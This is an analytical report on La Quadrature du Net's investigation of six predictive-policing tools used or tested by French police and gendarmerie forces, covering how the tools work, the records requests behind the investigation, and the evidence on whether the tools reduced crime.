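# La Quadrature du Net's Technopolice campaign on predictive policing in France

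## The campaign, the police forces and the investigation

La Quadrature du Net is a French association that defends digital rights and campaigns against state surveillance. It leads Technopolice, a participatory campaign launched by dozens of human-rights organisations in September 2019, whose members document and oppose new surveillance technology in French cities. The launch statement, La Quadrature du Net's *Technopolice*, mainly targets automated analysis of video from street cameras and predictive policing, the use of software to forecast where offences are likely from past crime and other data. The campaign's starting point was Marseille's announcement in late 2017 of a "big data observatory" for public safety, which came while the French media were busy with predictive policing in the United States and social credit in China, according to a slide presentation (Technopolice, 2020).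 The association has since investigated six forecasting tools that French forces used or tested, and it wants a ban on all such software.

### Forecasting places, not people

France has no official definition of predictive policing. Margot Chambon, who surveyed French practice, found only definitions attempted by scholars and in various reports. A March 2019 report from an interior ministry study centre describes it as police using data and other indicators to calculate the probability of a future crime, a description broad enough to cover two quite different activities.

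A place-based program starts from a list of recorded offences, each with a date and location. It divides the territory into zones, often adds facts about each zone (shops, metro stations, average income, the weather), and calculates a risk score for each zone over a coming period, such as six hours or a week. The output is usually a heat map, which an officer uses to decide where to send patrols. All six French tools are place-based. A person-based system instead scores a named individual, for example to estimate how likely they are to reoffend. The British civil-liberties organisation Statewatch distinguishes the two in its synthesis of European practice, and lists what police may do based on either kind of prediction, from identity checks and searches to raids on people's homes.

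A place-based system doesn't give individuals a score they could ask to see. Its consequences fall on whoever lives in the shaded zone or drives through it.

### Three kinds of police force

The national police, whose officers are civil servants under the interior ministry, mostly covers cities. The gendarmerie covers rural and small-town France. Its members have military status, but since 2009 they too have answered to the interior ministry. Both forces have full powers to investigate offences and keep order.

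A municipal police force exists only where a mayor's office has created one. In 2020, 3,681 of France's 34,839 municipalities had one, or about one in ten, according to La Quadrature du Net's *'Predictive' Policing in France* (2025). Municipal officers take their orders from the mayor and cannot work outside the municipality. They can record offences, issue fines and arrest a person caught in the act, but they must take that person to one of the national forces. They have no general power to check identities and no access to the main national police database.

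French law also separates judicial policing, which investigates offences under a judge's authority, from administrative policing, which tries to prevent them. Police need no suspect to carry out an administrative identity check, but they need objective evidence of a threat to public order. A map of likely car thefts does not identify a suspect either, so its ordinary use counts as administrative policing.

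The police forces get their software in different ways. The national police is used to buying from companies. The gendarmerie is more inclined to build its own, and its criminal-intelligence service developed PAVED, which forecasts burglaries and vehicle thefts. Municipal forces don't develop software, and town halls equip them through tenders and contracts with private firms. Edicia, a company in Nantes, supplies Smart Police, and the energy group Engie supplies M-Pulse, which it built with the city of Marseille. Etalab, the government's public-data office, developed PredVol, which forecasts car thefts, without the national police or the gendarmerie, and both then tried it out.

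One ministry holds the documents on PAVED, so if it does not answer, anyone looking for them has hardly anyone else to ask. The documents on Smart Police are spread over hundreds of town halls, some of which may be more willing to release them than others.

### From the first warnings to two editions

La Quadrature du Net began documenting predictive policing tools in 2017 and called for a ban on them in a post on the Technopolice blog on 23 July 2020. The English edition of its report dates the call to 2017 too, but cites only the 2020 post for it. The French edition, *La police prédictive en France* (2024), gives 2017 only as the year the documentation began, which is the safer reading.

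The association found that current information and real public debate were lacking, and in spring 2022 it started a fuller investigation. Edlira Nano and Félix Tréguer prepared the French edition, dated 18 January 2024, with the campaign's working group and editorial support from Fair Trials, a British organisation then coordinating a European project on automated tools in policing. Tréguer also wrote *Technopolice* (2024), a book on police surveillance and artificial intelligence, which La Vie des idées (2025) reviewed.

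The English edition, by the same two authors (Nano now appears as Eda), is dated January 2025 and came out that May. Statewatch, which had by then become the coordinator of the European series, supported the publication with money from a foundation project, printed in the edition as the "European & Society AI Fund". Statewatch's notice of publication, *France*, uses the word "translation", which understates the changes.

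The largest addition is an opening chapter on the French forces and their databases. Much of it concerns the TAJ, the main national file on suspects and victims, which holds almost 20 million records and around 10 million photographs of faces. Nano and Tréguer describe officers running facial recognition on those photographs during ordinary identity checks, which the law does not allow. They also report that the national police inspectorate opened 56 investigations in 2022 into misuse of police data, up from 27 in 2020. This is useful background on how French police treat their data, but it is not evidence about forecasting.

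The English edition also makes some smaller changes. It opens the critical chapter with the discrimination argument, whereas the French edition began with the confusion of correlation and causation. It adds that the maker of MapRevelation, one of the two lesser tools, closed down in May 2024. It also calls this class of software "automated decision-making" systems, whereas the French edition called them "semi-automated" decision aids. The French term is more accurate, since in the cases described an officer still reads the map and decides what to do.

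Nano and Tréguer write openly as advocates. Both editions end with a demand for a ban, an appeal for leaked documents and a request for donations.

### How a records request works

The investigation relied first on the French right of access to administrative documents. Anyone can request specific documents from an authority by e-mail or letter. According to Service-Public's official guide, *Access to administrative documents*, the right covers files, reports, studies, minutes, statistics and circulars produced or received by a state service, a town hall, a public institution or a private body with a public-service task. The authority has one month to answer. CADA, the commission for disputes over access, explains in its *Rapport d'activité 2025* that the law treats silence after that month as a refusal.

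The applicant then has two months from the refusal, whether stated or implied by silence, to refer the case to that commission, CADA, according to Anafé (2024), an association that assists foreigners at the border. The referral has to include a precise list of the documents and a copy of the original request, according to a practical guide by the higher-education union SNESUP (2025). CADA is supposed to give its opinion within a month. If the opinion is favourable, the authority has another month to tell the commission whether it will comply.

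The authority can decline to follow CADA's opinion, because it is not binding. The applicant can then only go to the administrative court, within two months. One deputy described this sequence in a written question to the justice minister at the Assemblée nationale. CADA's list of favourable opinions for 2021 has columns for whether the authority followed each one, any lawsuit, and its outcome.

An authority that never replies can delay a case from reaching a judge by about three months, even if the applicant and the commission (CADA) both act promptly. In practice the delay is probably longer. CADA warned in its 2025 report that, without more staff or deep reform, the number of referrals would lead to slower replies or poorer opinions.

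### Who was asked, and who answered

From spring 2022, La Quadrature du Net sent several rounds of requests to the interior ministry, local authorities and the CNIL, the French data protection authority. It asked for information on the software, impact studies, internal documentation, correspondence between companies and local authorities, and source code. It reports that very few of these requests succeeded.

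The interior ministry was the least responsive authority and never answered the requests about PAVED. The developers of PredVol and PAVED had said that their tools drew on a set of more than 600 neighbourhood statistics from INSEE, the national statistics institute, and La Quadrature du Net asked for the list. INSEE replied that it knew of no use of its statistics in predictive policing and forwarded the request to the ministry, which did not answer. The association then went to CADA, which issued a favourable opinion, but the ministry ignored that too. Neither edition mentions a lawsuit to obtain the list.

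INSEE's answer is easy to believe because, according to the developers, the figures were open data, which anyone can download without telling the institute why. The ministry doesn't have that excuse because it runs the police.

The ministry did reply at least once. Edicia's website lists departments of the ministry as customers, and when the association asked about this, the ministry said it had no connection with the company.

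In the English edition, the association counts fifteen requests about Smart Police, and in the French, "une quinzaine" (about fifteen). The requests produced useful material, including the user manual, a price from the city of Bourges and a set of documents from Libourne. The association mainly wanted to know whether any municipal force had used the forecasting module that Edicia sells with the software. Only Nice answered directly, indicating that it had never used the module. Libourne's documents did not mention it, and Marseille did not reply. This is thin evidence in either direction, because even if each request went to a different town, fifteen would reach fewer than one in twenty of the 350 or more forces that Edicia claims as customers.

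Marseille had been more open about M-Pulse. The association obtained the technical specification, the city's data-sharing agreement with the interior ministry, and a July 2020 letter in which the head of legal affairs explained the algorithm. But the left-wing majority that won the city in June 2020, after promising a moratorium on police surveillance technology, declined most interview requests. It also did not answer records requests, again despite a favourable opinion from CADA. The association had a similar experience with MapRevelation. It obtained Montpellier's documents around 2020, but towns that had used the tool did not answer its most recent requests.

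La Quadrature du Net wrote to the CNIL in March 2022 and again in November 2023. In December 2023 the CNIL replied that it had never received or produced any document relating to Smart Police. The association infers that the CNIL never took an interest in the product, which is fair, and troubling given how many municipal forces use it. But in a summary on its website, *Predictive Policing in France*, the association stretches the reply to cover "predictive policing software" in general. That cannot be right, because the CNIL wrote in a letter about the Marseille project that it had asked for the specification, given it a first reading and then contacted the mayor, and that specification included forecasting crime among the uses.

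Nano and Tréguer call the opacity around these tools "deliberately maintained". The record of requests shows that a determined applicant could not get the documents through the ordinary procedure, but it is weaker evidence of intent. They also note that France ranks very poorly for freedom of information, and an overloaded office can lose a letter without meaning to hide anything. The case of the INSEE variables is harder to explain as an accident, because by then CADA had told the ministry that it ought to release the list.

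### What the other sources can establish

Because so few documents were available, much of the account had to rely on other material, which varies a good deal in strength.

Some of the evidence comes from the developers. Colonel Patrick Perrot, the main designer of PAVED, published research articles from 2014 onwards. Florian Gauthier, who did most of the work on PredVol, described it in a blog post in January 2018, and Edicia filed a patent the same year. These texts are good evidence of what a developer meant to build and which data went into it, but they provide little evidence of how officers later used the tool. A patent is weaker evidence than the other texts because a company can patent functions it never finishes.

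Company websites and press interviews are sales material. Edicia announced in 2014 that nearly 470 municipalities had bought its software, but later put the figure at more than 350 municipal forces on its website. It may have lost customers or changed how it counts them, but outsiders cannot tell which.

The academic studies are few but independent of the association. Camille Gosselin interviewed officers for a 2019 report of the Paris region's planning institute. Cécile Godé, Sébastien Brion and Amélie Bohas followed fourteen officers through the eighteen-month trial of PAVED under a partnership with the gendarmerie, which later objected to the release of their full study. Interviews can establish what officers thought of a tool, but not whether crime fell. For that, Godé, Brion and Bohas cite *PAVED with good intentions* (2023), in which the economists Lecorps and Tissandier evaluated the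 same trial, which ran in 11 of France's 101 departments. A change in crime statistics where the gendarmerie tested PAVED would not show that any commander followed its maps.

La Quadrature du Net also relies on unnamed insiders, including people who had worked on these systems in the police or the gendarmerie. They can describe practices that nobody wrote down, and they are the only source for one of the most serious allegations, that prosecutors authorised vehicle checks because of PAVED's forecasts. La Quadrature du Net adds "if accurate" when it discusses this allegation. Readers cannot judge how well placed these insiders were, and the labels do not always help. The French text describes one speaker, quoted from Gosselin's report on the state of Paris police data, as an unidentified source, while the English text describes the same person as "a source with knowledge of the system".

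## What the documents show about each tool

All six tools map risk, but they forecast different things for different readers. Most of what outsiders know about the two national tools comes from their developers. La Quadrature du Net obtained working documents on Smart Police and M-Pulse from town halls.

| Tool | What it forecasts | Period | Intended reader | Fullest source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
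| PredVol | Car thefts | One day | Senior officers and patrols | Developer's blog post, two government reports |
| PAVED | Burglaries and vehicle thefts | Up to a week | Gendarmerie commanders | Designer's articles and lectures |
| Smart Police | Many types of offence and disturbance | Six-hour periods over one or two days | Municipal police commanders | User manual |
| M-Pulse | Trouble around planned events | Time of the event | Municipal police and city departments | Specification, data agreement, official letter |
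| Risk Terrain Modeling | Whichever offences the police select | Unclear | Paris police | Academic article, interviews |
| MapRevelation | Crime in general | 24 hours | Municipal and national forces | Montpellier's documents, company website |

### PredVol

Work on PredVol began in 2015. The name seems to combine PredPol, an American crime-forecasting program, with *vol*, the French for theft. According to the Chief Data Officer's *2015 Report to the Prime Minister on data governance* (2016), the government's data scientists were developing the model with the interior ministry's office for security technology, to improve patrols in the Oise department, north of Paris. La Quadrature du Net writes that the national police and the gendarmerie took no part in developing it. That may be true of their officers, but the ministry's technical staff did take part.

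The 2016 test of PredVol took place in Oise. The introductions to both editions of La Quadrature du Net's report wrongly place it in Val-d'Oise, a different department, but the English edition's chapter on PredVol gives the correct one, following Gauthier's own post for Etalab. The Chief Data Officer's *Data as an Essential Infrastructure* (2019) also names two towns in Oise: the developers first demonstrated the tool to the police in Compiègne, and officers in Beauvais then tried it.

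Car theft is a convenient offence to forecast because victims report more than 90% of cases, so few are missing from police records. Gauthier justified the project with two maps of Oise in 2014, one of patrols and one of thefts. Some areas with many thefts had many patrols, while others had hardly any. This is a good argument for showing officers a map of thefts, but a weaker one for forecasting, because the mismatch is visible without a forecast.

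The developers took three years of car-theft records from the software the two forces use to write up their cases. Each theft was one row of data, with coordinates, a date and sometimes the car's make, model and colour. They matched the coordinates to INSEE's neighbourhood units, which have about 2,000 residents each, and added more than 600 socio-demographic variables for every unit, including unemployment, school attendance, average age and the number of shops nearby. They also added daily data on the weather and on whether there had been a car theft there or in a neighbouring area on either of the previous two days. Only the daily data could change a neighbourhood's predicted risk from one day to the next, because the socio-demographic variables hardly change in that time. Gauthier wanted to gather as many variables as possible without preconceptions, then let machine learning, in which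 a program works out rules from past examples, pick the best predictors.

The Chief Data Officer reported that, in a test on past data, patrols in the 10% of areas the model ranked riskiest each day would have covered more than half of the thefts in the last five months of 2014. That is over five times what the same patrols would cover if thefts were spread evenly. A theft counts as covered if it happened in an area with a patrol, whether or not the patrol would have prevented it. The report does not compare the model with a simple map of earlier thefts, which might have done nearly as well because thieves often return to the same places.

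Gauthier's later choice of algorithm makes this more plausible. He tried three, one apparently of the same type as PredPol's, and kept the simplest, a predictive heat map, because its results were about as good as the others'. A heat map normally needs only the places and dates of past offences. The 600 variables may therefore have mattered a good deal in the research but little or not at all in the tool that officers tried. The code would settle the question, but Etalab has not published it.

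Senior officers received a daily forecast of car-theft risk, a map of past thefts and a classification of neighbourhoods by the kinds of offence committed there. La Quadrature du Net adds that patrols had PredVol on their tablets, in particular those of the anti-crime brigade, a plain-clothes police unit. But according to the Chief Data Officer, the brigade tested MapVHL, which shows where thieves took cars and where police recovered them. The Chief Data Officer says the developers built it because officers wanted a simple way to look up past thefts before anyone invested in a predictive model. Both accounts could be true if the software first had both the forecasts and the map and later lost the forecasts, which is roughly how Gauthier described it. But the tablet test is poor evidence that patrols spent six months following forecasts.

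### PAVED

The full name of the gendarmerie's tool translates as "evolving crime analysis and visualisation platform". The gendarmerie's criminal-intelligence service was researching forecasting models by 2015, and some testing seems to have taken place before the official trial of October 2017 to April 2019. In *Question écrite n° 89999*, a parliamentary question from before that trial, the deputy Philippe Goujon told the interior minister that the gendarmerie was testing its own crime-prediction software in Brittany, Picardy and Eure-et-Loir. Picardy included Oise, so he may have partly meant PredVol.

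Colonel Perrot set out the approach in a 2014 article. He wrote that analysts should first look for early signs of a change in crime, such as a new drug or a rise in the price of copper. They should then use regression to explain the level of an offence, and finally forecast that level from past figures for the same offence.

Regression measures how one quantity varies with others. To relate burglaries to residents' income and age, an analyst could write:

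burglaries = *a* + *b* × average income + *c* × average age

A computer then chooses *a*, *b* and *c* so that the formula fits the recorded burglaries across all areas as closely as possible. If *c* is near zero, age adds little once income is in the formula, and the analyst can drop age. A large *b* doesn't show that income causes burglary, because people in richer areas may have insurance and report more break-ins.

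Time-series forecasting extends an area's own record into the future, so it needs no explanation of this kind. In exponential smoothing, one of the methods Perrot listed in 2017, the next forecast is a weighted average of the latest count and the previous forecast. Suppose last week's forecast was 10 burglaries, the real number was 14, and the latest count has a weight of 0.3. The next forecast is then 0.3 × 14 + 0.7 × 10, or 11.2. Perrot also listed autoregressive moving-average models, which use several earlier counts and the errors of earlier forecasts, and neural networks, which can fit much more complicated patterns. It remains unclear how PAVED combined all these methods.

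According to La Quadrature du Net's summary of the 2017 article, Perrot trained the model on crime data from 2008 to 2014, evaluated it on data from 2014 and then forecast crime for 2015. If the same 2014 data was used for both training and evaluation, the evaluation was too easy, because the model had been trained on the data used to test it. For the trial, PAVED used nine years of burglary and vehicle theft data from the national crime observatory.

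PAVED also drew on INSEE's neighbourhood statistics. Perrot wrote in 2016 that it used only 15 of the 687 candidate variables. The gendarmerie chose the 15 by regression. Perrot explained the small number by saying that INSEE's figures dated from 2011 and 2012. This is only a partial explanation, because the figures' age makes all 687 variables less reliable and gives no reason to prefer these 15. The choice also needs checking on fresh data, because a test that lets through one unrelated variable in twenty would let through about 34 of 687 unrelated variables by chance.

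The gendarmerie has not published the full list of 15 variables. La Quadrature du Net established that it covers the size of the population, residents' age, sex and schooling, their nationality and immigration background, and the income and make-up of households. Any of these categories may include several variables, so it is unclear how many of the 15 are still unknown.

Screenshots from a 2021 lecture by Perrot show two views. In the first, the commander selects an offence and sees a heat map running from green to red. One chart beside it ranks the areas most likely to be affected. Another ranks the socio-demographic variables with the most influence on that offence, so the commander could see which characteristics of residents were associated with burglary.

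The second view contains forecasts for individual days. Perrot thought the 24-hour forecasts were not very reliable, because time passes before an offence reaches the police records and then PAVED's database. He considered the forecasts for the following week the best. This suited PAVED's purpose, which was to help commanders decide how many officers to send to each zone over the coming days. Patrols had no access to it. The gendarmerie called it a "decision-support tool" in the media and avoided the phrase "predictive policing". La Quadrature du Net regards this wording as tactical, but concedes that it is more accurate.

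### Smart Police

Edicia's product mainly replaces paperwork. The company dates from 2013, when Vincent Loubert, a former consultant, bought a small software firm founded by a retired police officer. In 2018, a journalist visiting Maurepas, a town near Paris, saw the product used for tasks that don't require forecasting: municipal officers wrote reports on their phones and issued a parking ticket in 30 seconds instead of two minutes, while their chief followed the patrols on a screen.

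The user manual is the best evidence on Smart Police, because it shows the software's screens and options. Officers enter each incident with its location, the type of offence and the identity and contact details of suspects or witnesses, and they can scan an identity card to save typing. They use another menu to log residents' requests, for example about noise or a dangerous animal.

A module called "active vigilance" records alerts about past and future events, such as a football match next Sunday. La Quadrature du Net points out that an alert could also be a rumour about an unauthorised gathering that an officer heard in the street or saw on social media, which may be illegal to record. A commander can turn an alert into a mission for a patrol, whose reports also go into the system.

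Both complaints and alerts feed the forecasting module, "predict", which only commanding officers can open. The manual also lists officer deployment and connected outside applications, such as social media, as sources for the module. But people who knew the product told La Quadrature du Net that the social-media connection was still being planned in 2022.

The module displays a map of the town for each six-hour period over the next 24 or 48 hours. It colours high-risk neighbourhoods red, medium-risk ones orange and no-risk ones blue. The commander can lay the planned patrols over the map and adjust the schedule.

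Each neighbourhood takes the colour of its highest risk among the types the user has selected. In the manual's example, the neighbourhood of La Bordette drops from high to low risk when the user deselects traffic violations. With every type selected, a commander would see the same red for a high risk of traffic violations as for a high risk of much more serious offences.

The manual has far less on how the module calculates these risks, so La Quadrature du Net relies on papers by an Edicia data scientist and on unnamed sources. The module uses machine learning for common events, because this method needs many past examples. For rare events, Edicia's staff hold workshops with police officers and turn what they hear into decision trees (sequences of branching questions). According to the sources, one idea from these workshops was that petty crime encourages more serious crime. The basic model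 has 300 general categories, which Edicia can adjust for each customer.

Edicia's 2018 patent describes a more ambitious system that could also use urban planning, weather, socio-demographic and electoral data. It defines risk by an event's likelihood, severity and detectability, but describes only vaguely how the system works. The passage on data sources that La Quadrature du Net quotes from the manual mentions no statistics on residents. The evidence that Smart Police uses socio-demographic variables therefore consists of a patent and the company's stated plans. This is much weaker than the evidence for PAVED, whose designer described the variables himself.

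Edicia has made even bigger claims in its marketing. In 2014 its marketing director described software that would pick up a rumour of a giant party and estimate the crowd at 10,000 in good weather or 2,000 in bad. The company's website has since advertised that Libourne gives the gendarmerie a daily risk map for the next 24 hours. But the module doesn't appear in Libourne's own documents, and Nice implied in its reply that it had never used it. That reply could be consistent with what La Quadrature du Net heard about the workshops, although the group thinks the two conflict. Other towns could have attended, and officers can help refine a model without ever sending out a patrol because of it.

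The manual also shows a home page without the forecasting module, so a town can have Smart Police without the forecasts. Edicia counts 350 or more forces as customers, but that figure includes any that don't use forecasting. The number that use it could be quite small, and no document from a town hall confirms even one regular user.

The only known price is for the basic functions. Bourges, which has 65,000 inhabitants and 45 municipal officers, paid €18,000 for 18 months, or about €22 per officer per month. La Quadrature du Net makes the reasonable guess that forecasting costs considerably more, because each city's data and settings need a lot of work.

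### M-Pulse

In its technical specification of January 2017, Marseille asked bidders for a platform that would analyse what happened yesterday, assess the situation today and anticipate what would probably come next. The city wanted it to cover crime and public safety, the use of public space, and traffic and parking.

The possible data included municipal police reports and fines, information from hospitals, the transport network, the port and the fire service, traffic camera images, and interior ministry databases. The city also wanted to assess "the risk of dangerous gatherings by analysing tweets", which meant identifying who was organising a gathering and who had posted about it first. The designers hoped that telecom operators would supply location data from mobile phones so they could map where people were.

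Engie built a much more modest system, which from 2019 gave the city an interface that brought data together and a web map that displayed them. The pilot covered only the use of public space. The map showed markets, demonstrations, sports events, roadworks, film shoots, accidents, illegal parking, damage to property and police operations. City officials wanted to know, for instance, whether two events would get in each other's way and how much of an area the cameras covered. La Quadrature du Net suggests that the city may have left out crime forecasting for legal reasons, for simplicity or to make the project more acceptable.

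The tool used more than 3.5 million data points from a calendar of tourist and cultural events, municipal bylaws and permits, the locations of surveillance cameras, and the municipal police's complaints and tickets. Some of the police data came from an app called iPolice, which is probably a version of Smart Police.

Under the data-sharing agreement of January 2020, the interior ministry would provide only information about announced events, planned police operations and official visits. The agreement doesn't cover the offences that the national police record in Marseille, and without those the city could hardly have forecast crime in general.

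The event map did involve some forecasting. In the letter of July 2020, Marseille's head of legal affairs wrote that the learning model used "random forests". A random forest combines the answers of many decision trees, each built from a random part of the data, so that an oddity in one part has less effect on the result. For a planned event, M-Pulse finds similar past events, calculates a score from what happened near them and applies it to the new event. A street market would get its score from the disturbances or illegal parking around earlier markets of the same kind. The official added that the city had no impact assessment to release, because it did not consider the processing a high risk to people's rights.

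Christophe Hugon, the city councillor responsible for open data since 2020, has said that M-Pulse turned out to be "simply a public service management project". This fairly describes most of the map, but not the scoring in the letter. In 2023 he presented a public version without forecasts or police information, where residents can look up markets and events. The city will not comment on how the police use their version.

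The project had a budget of €1.5 million, of which the European Union and the Bouches-du-Rhône authorities each paid €600,000. The interface and the map cost €1 million. The budget for the city's 500 new surveillance cameras, by comparison, was €40 million.

### Risk Terrain Modeling and MapRevelation

Much less is known about the remaining tools. Two academics at Rutgers University in the United States developed Risk Terrain Modeling, and a statistician at the French crime observatory worked with the university to test it. The Paris police's local-security division has used it to allocate officers. The program compares recorded offences with features of the street, such as metro stations, bars, pharmacies, schools and lighting, and gives each place a risk value based on its features. It does not appear to use statistics on residents. MapRevelation, from the company Sûreté Globale, used past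 offences to map the zones where crime was most likely over the next 24 hours. La Quadrature du Net names eight municipal customers, including Montpellier, Lyon and Lille, and the company's website also listed national forces. But the border police used the software to produce statistics on irregular migration, so here too a customer was not necessarily using the forecasts. Unnamed sources said that the company had also trained MapRevelation on a terrorism database to predict attacks. That database has only 20 entries for France between 2016 and 2019.

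## Whether the tools worked

Outsiders are known to have measured the effect on crime in France of only one of the six tools, PAVED. The evidence on PredVol comes from officers who tried it, and the evidence on M-Pulse comes mainly from one insider. Smart Police has no comparable evidence, since no town hall has confirmed using its forecasts regularly. Jean-Luc Besson, who ran the geostatistics department at the French crime observatory, claimed in 2018 that Risk Terrain Modeling had a real impact on crime rates. La Quadrature du Net reports his claim without figures. It also cites another source, who thinks the police hardly check whether patrols simply move crime elsewhere.

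### What the users said

The people Camille Gosselin interviewed for the Paris region's planning institute were harshest about PredVol. In passages that La Quadrature du Net quotes, its users called the trial a "ridiculous experiment" and a "painful experience". One complained that the forecasts were inaccurate and that the zones had "no geographical relevance whatsoever".

The complaint about the zones makes sense because PredVol's zones had roughly equal populations, so a single rural zone could cover a very large area. A patrol can't do much with a warning that covers so much ground. The complaint about accuracy is harder to judge, because officers come across few car thefts on patrol and so have little chance to notice whether a forecast is better than guessing. The model had done well in the developers' own test on past data, and the officers may have been unimpressed because they already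 knew the areas it picked out.

Gosselin's findings on PAVED are milder. The tool's harshest critics told her that its predictive power was limited because it relied mostly on past data. She found that senior officers mainly used it to match staffing to crime across their territory. She thought it was too early to say that policing had really changed, and saw PAVED as continuing a trend towards management by targets.

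In *The Affordance-Actualization Process in a Predictive Policing Context*, Godé, Brion and Bohas (2020) compared what officers thought PAVED would let them do with what they managed to do. An "affordance" is an action that a tool makes possible. They found that officers used the system in different ways and got all, some or none of the benefits they expected. According to La Quadrature du Net, the 14 officers in the study got some of the help they had hoped for with planning patrols, but not with catching offenders. The officers valued the help with management more than the forecasts.

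Fourteen officers can describe a range of experiences, but they can't show how common each one was across the force. The gendarmerie probably knows more than outsiders do. Since February 2020, its headquarters has had the results of a study it declined to release, *Résultats d'enquête sur l'usage du système prédictif PAVED* (Brion, Godé and Bohas, 2020), which also covers PAVED's effect on decisions.

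### The gendarmerie's own figures

The gendarmerie evaluated PAVED's effectiveness, though not well, so La Quadrature du Net is wrong when it writes at one point that this "has never been evaluated". *Gendarmes still struggle to predict future crime despite new software* (Léchenet, September 2019) describes a note from the gendarmerie's criminal-intelligence service to headquarters, which the news site Mediapart had obtained. According to the note, burglaries fell by an average of 8.85% in the 11 trial departments in 2018, against 7.78% nationally. General Richard Lizurey, the head of the gendarmerie, had already told deputies in October 2018 that the trial departments had done better on burglaries than all the others.

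Léchenet repeated the comparison with published crime data for January to October 2018 and got the opposite result. Burglaries fell by 6.8% in the trial departments and by 8.5% across all the areas the gendarmerie polices. He wondered whether the gendarmerie had picked a favourable period or counted only some kinds of burglary, but it didn't answer his questions. It may also have averaged the percentages for the 11 departments, which would give a small department as much weight as a large one.

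Neither comparison is strong evidence. Among the trial departments, the change in burglaries ranged from a fall of 33.95% in Puy-de-Dôme to a rise of 22.22% in Loire-Atlantique. When departments vary this much, a gap of one or two percentage points between two groups can easily arise by chance.

According to the note, 83% of burglaries also fell within an average of 2.24 km of a predicted location, and the distance for vehicle offences was 3.15 km. A circle with a radius of 2.24 km covers almost 16 square kilometres. As Léchenet points out, 65% of the municipalities in gendarmerie areas are smaller than 15 square kilometres, so such a forecast often does little more than name a municipality. Like the result of PredVol's test, the 83% figure needs to be compared with a simple map of past offences, because marking more locations would raise it even if the forecasts were poor.

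### Comparing the trial areas with the rest

The economists Lecorps and Tissandier used a stronger method. They took monthly counts of burglaries and vehicle thefts for each gendarmerie jurisdiction and compared the change in the trial areas with the change elsewhere. For example, if thefts fell from 100 to 90 a month in the trial areas and from 80 to 76 elsewhere, the estimated effect of PAVED would be the difference between the two drops, or 6 fewer thefts a month.

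With many areas and months, economists make the same comparison with a formula known as two-way fixed effects:

thefts = *area level* + *month effect* + *b* × PAVED + error

PAVED is 1 for a trial area during the trial and 0 otherwise. The area level accounts for lasting differences between places, such as whether they have a busy main road. The month effect accounts for changes that affect all areas alike, such as the summer holidays. The number *b* is the estimated effect of PAVED.

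This only works if thefts in the trial areas would otherwise have followed the same trend as thefts in the comparison areas. That may not hold, because the departments were not chosen at random. If the gendarmerie chose departments where thefts had just peaked, thefts would probably have fallen anyway, and the estimated effect of PAVED would include that fall. The economists therefore also used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to comparison areas whose earlier record resembles that of the trial areas. This helps correct for different trends before the trial, but not for any other measure against car theft that started in the same departments at the same time.

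In the 2023 version of their paper, Lecorps and Tissandier found a statistically significant fall in vehicle thefts with both methods and no detectable effect on burglaries. Most of their results showed no rise in vehicle theft near the trial areas. They concluded that PAVED had probably deterred thieves rather than just moving them to nearby areas.

La Quadrature du Net, citing the 2022 working paper, puts the fall in vehicle thefts at "between -5% and -3% per 10,000 inhabitants", or 114 to 68 fewer thefts a year in each trial department. A percentage per 10,000 inhabitants makes no sense, but the economists almost certainly measured thefts per 10,000 inhabitants and found that this rate fell by 3% to 5%. 114 is 5% of 2,280 and 68 is 3% of about 2,270, so both ends of the range imply nearly the same yearly total for a department. Across the 11 departments, that is about 750 to 1,250 fewer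 thefts a year.

In the 2025 version, *PAVED With Good Intentions?*, Lecorps and Tissandier tried several alternative estimates of what would have happened without PAVED. They still found no detectable effect on burglaries. For vehicle theft, they now report only small variations, which were not "consistent or robust" across the alternatives. The earlier finding therefore seems to have depended on the choice of comparison. Lecorps and Tissandier list the paper as under revision for the *International Review of Law and Economics*, so the result could change again.

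In the summary of its English edition, La Quadrature du Net writes that the tools have "little to no impact on crime". This went further than its evidence, because the only statistical study it cites had found a fall in vehicle theft, as the association reports later in the same edition. The new result in the 2025 version makes the claim a fair description of what is known about PAVED, although a real effect of 1% or 2% could easily go undetected in figures that vary this much. For the other tools, "no evidence of an impact" would be more accurate.

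Even a clear fall in vehicle theft wouldn't have shown that the forecasts worked because, as Léchenet reports, the gendarmerie gave users no specific instructions and did not require them to use the software. If thefts did fall, extra patrols may have been the reason, as the association suggests, and commanders could have directed those patrols with an ordinary map of past thefts. To separate the two explanations, the gendarmerie would have had to send equal numbers of patrols to two groups of areas and give the forecasts to commanders in only one group.

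There is also some reason to doubt that modest changes in patrols have much effect on crime. The discussion paper *Police Patrols and Crime* covers an attempt to increase police presence by realistic amounts in more than 6,000 small areas. GPS devices worn by officers confirmed that patrolling changed, but the economists detected no effect on crime, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out even fairly small ones. If commanders in the PAVED trial moved only a few patrols, good forecasts might have made no visible difference.

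### Deterrence or arrests

The gendarmerie said PAVED was meant to deter thieves by placing patrols better. Colonel Laurent Collorig, who was in charge of intelligence at the service that developed it, described two ways gendarmes used the software during the trial, neither of which needed to produce an arrest. Léchenet reports that some units put officers at the places marked in red, while others visited the mayor of a threatened village to explain what to expect over the coming days.

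Besson (2020), in *La causalité est morte : vive la corrélation !*, took this idea to its limit by imagining a world of perfect forecasts. Police officers there would be judged by the number of offences they had failed to prevent, not by arrests or solved cases. An arrest would count as a failure, since it would mean that an offence had taken place. The same reasoning applies to any real tool for prevention.

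If PAVED is meant to deter crime, as the police argue, it doesn't matter much that it did not help the 14 officers catch offenders. La Quadrature du Net counts this against the tool because police working to targets are still judged by arrests, whatever PAVED's designers say. That may well explain why officers were disappointed, but it is not evidence that PAVED failed to prevent crime. However, effective deterrence should reduce thefts, and the 2025 estimates show no reliable reduction.

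Deterrence also makes the forecasts' accuracy hard to measure. If a patrol scares off a burglar at a predicted location, the forecast looks wrong. In its note, the gendarmerie claimed both that most burglaries happened near the predicted locations and that burglaries fell more where commanders had the tool. Both can be true, but the more burglaries the patrols prevented at those locations, the less accurate the forecasts would appear. The gendarmerie could have avoided this problem by withholding some forecasts from commanders and checking only those.

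One officer in Seine-et-Marne, east of Paris, told French television with satisfaction that the software had helped police push criminals "to other areas". Léchenet notes that this would improve one force's figures at the expense of another's. The 2023 results showed little sign of such displacement, but if the 2025 results are right, theft may not have fallen in the first place.

### Why the forecasts fell out of use

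La Quadrature du Net says "the most likely hypothesis" is that the technology added very little to what the police already knew or believed. It suggests the tools may also have been too complicated to run and maintain. It admits it cannot be sure, because the authorities have released so little information.

The hypothesis fits PredVol best, since the tool ended up mapping past thefts without forecasting new ones. Its developer, Florian Gauthier, told Léchenet he had found from talking to users that "what works is showing the history of the facts dynamically on a map". This is in effect a wall map with drawing pins that officers can take on patrol. Gauthier thought the map was useful even if it showed officers places they already knew.

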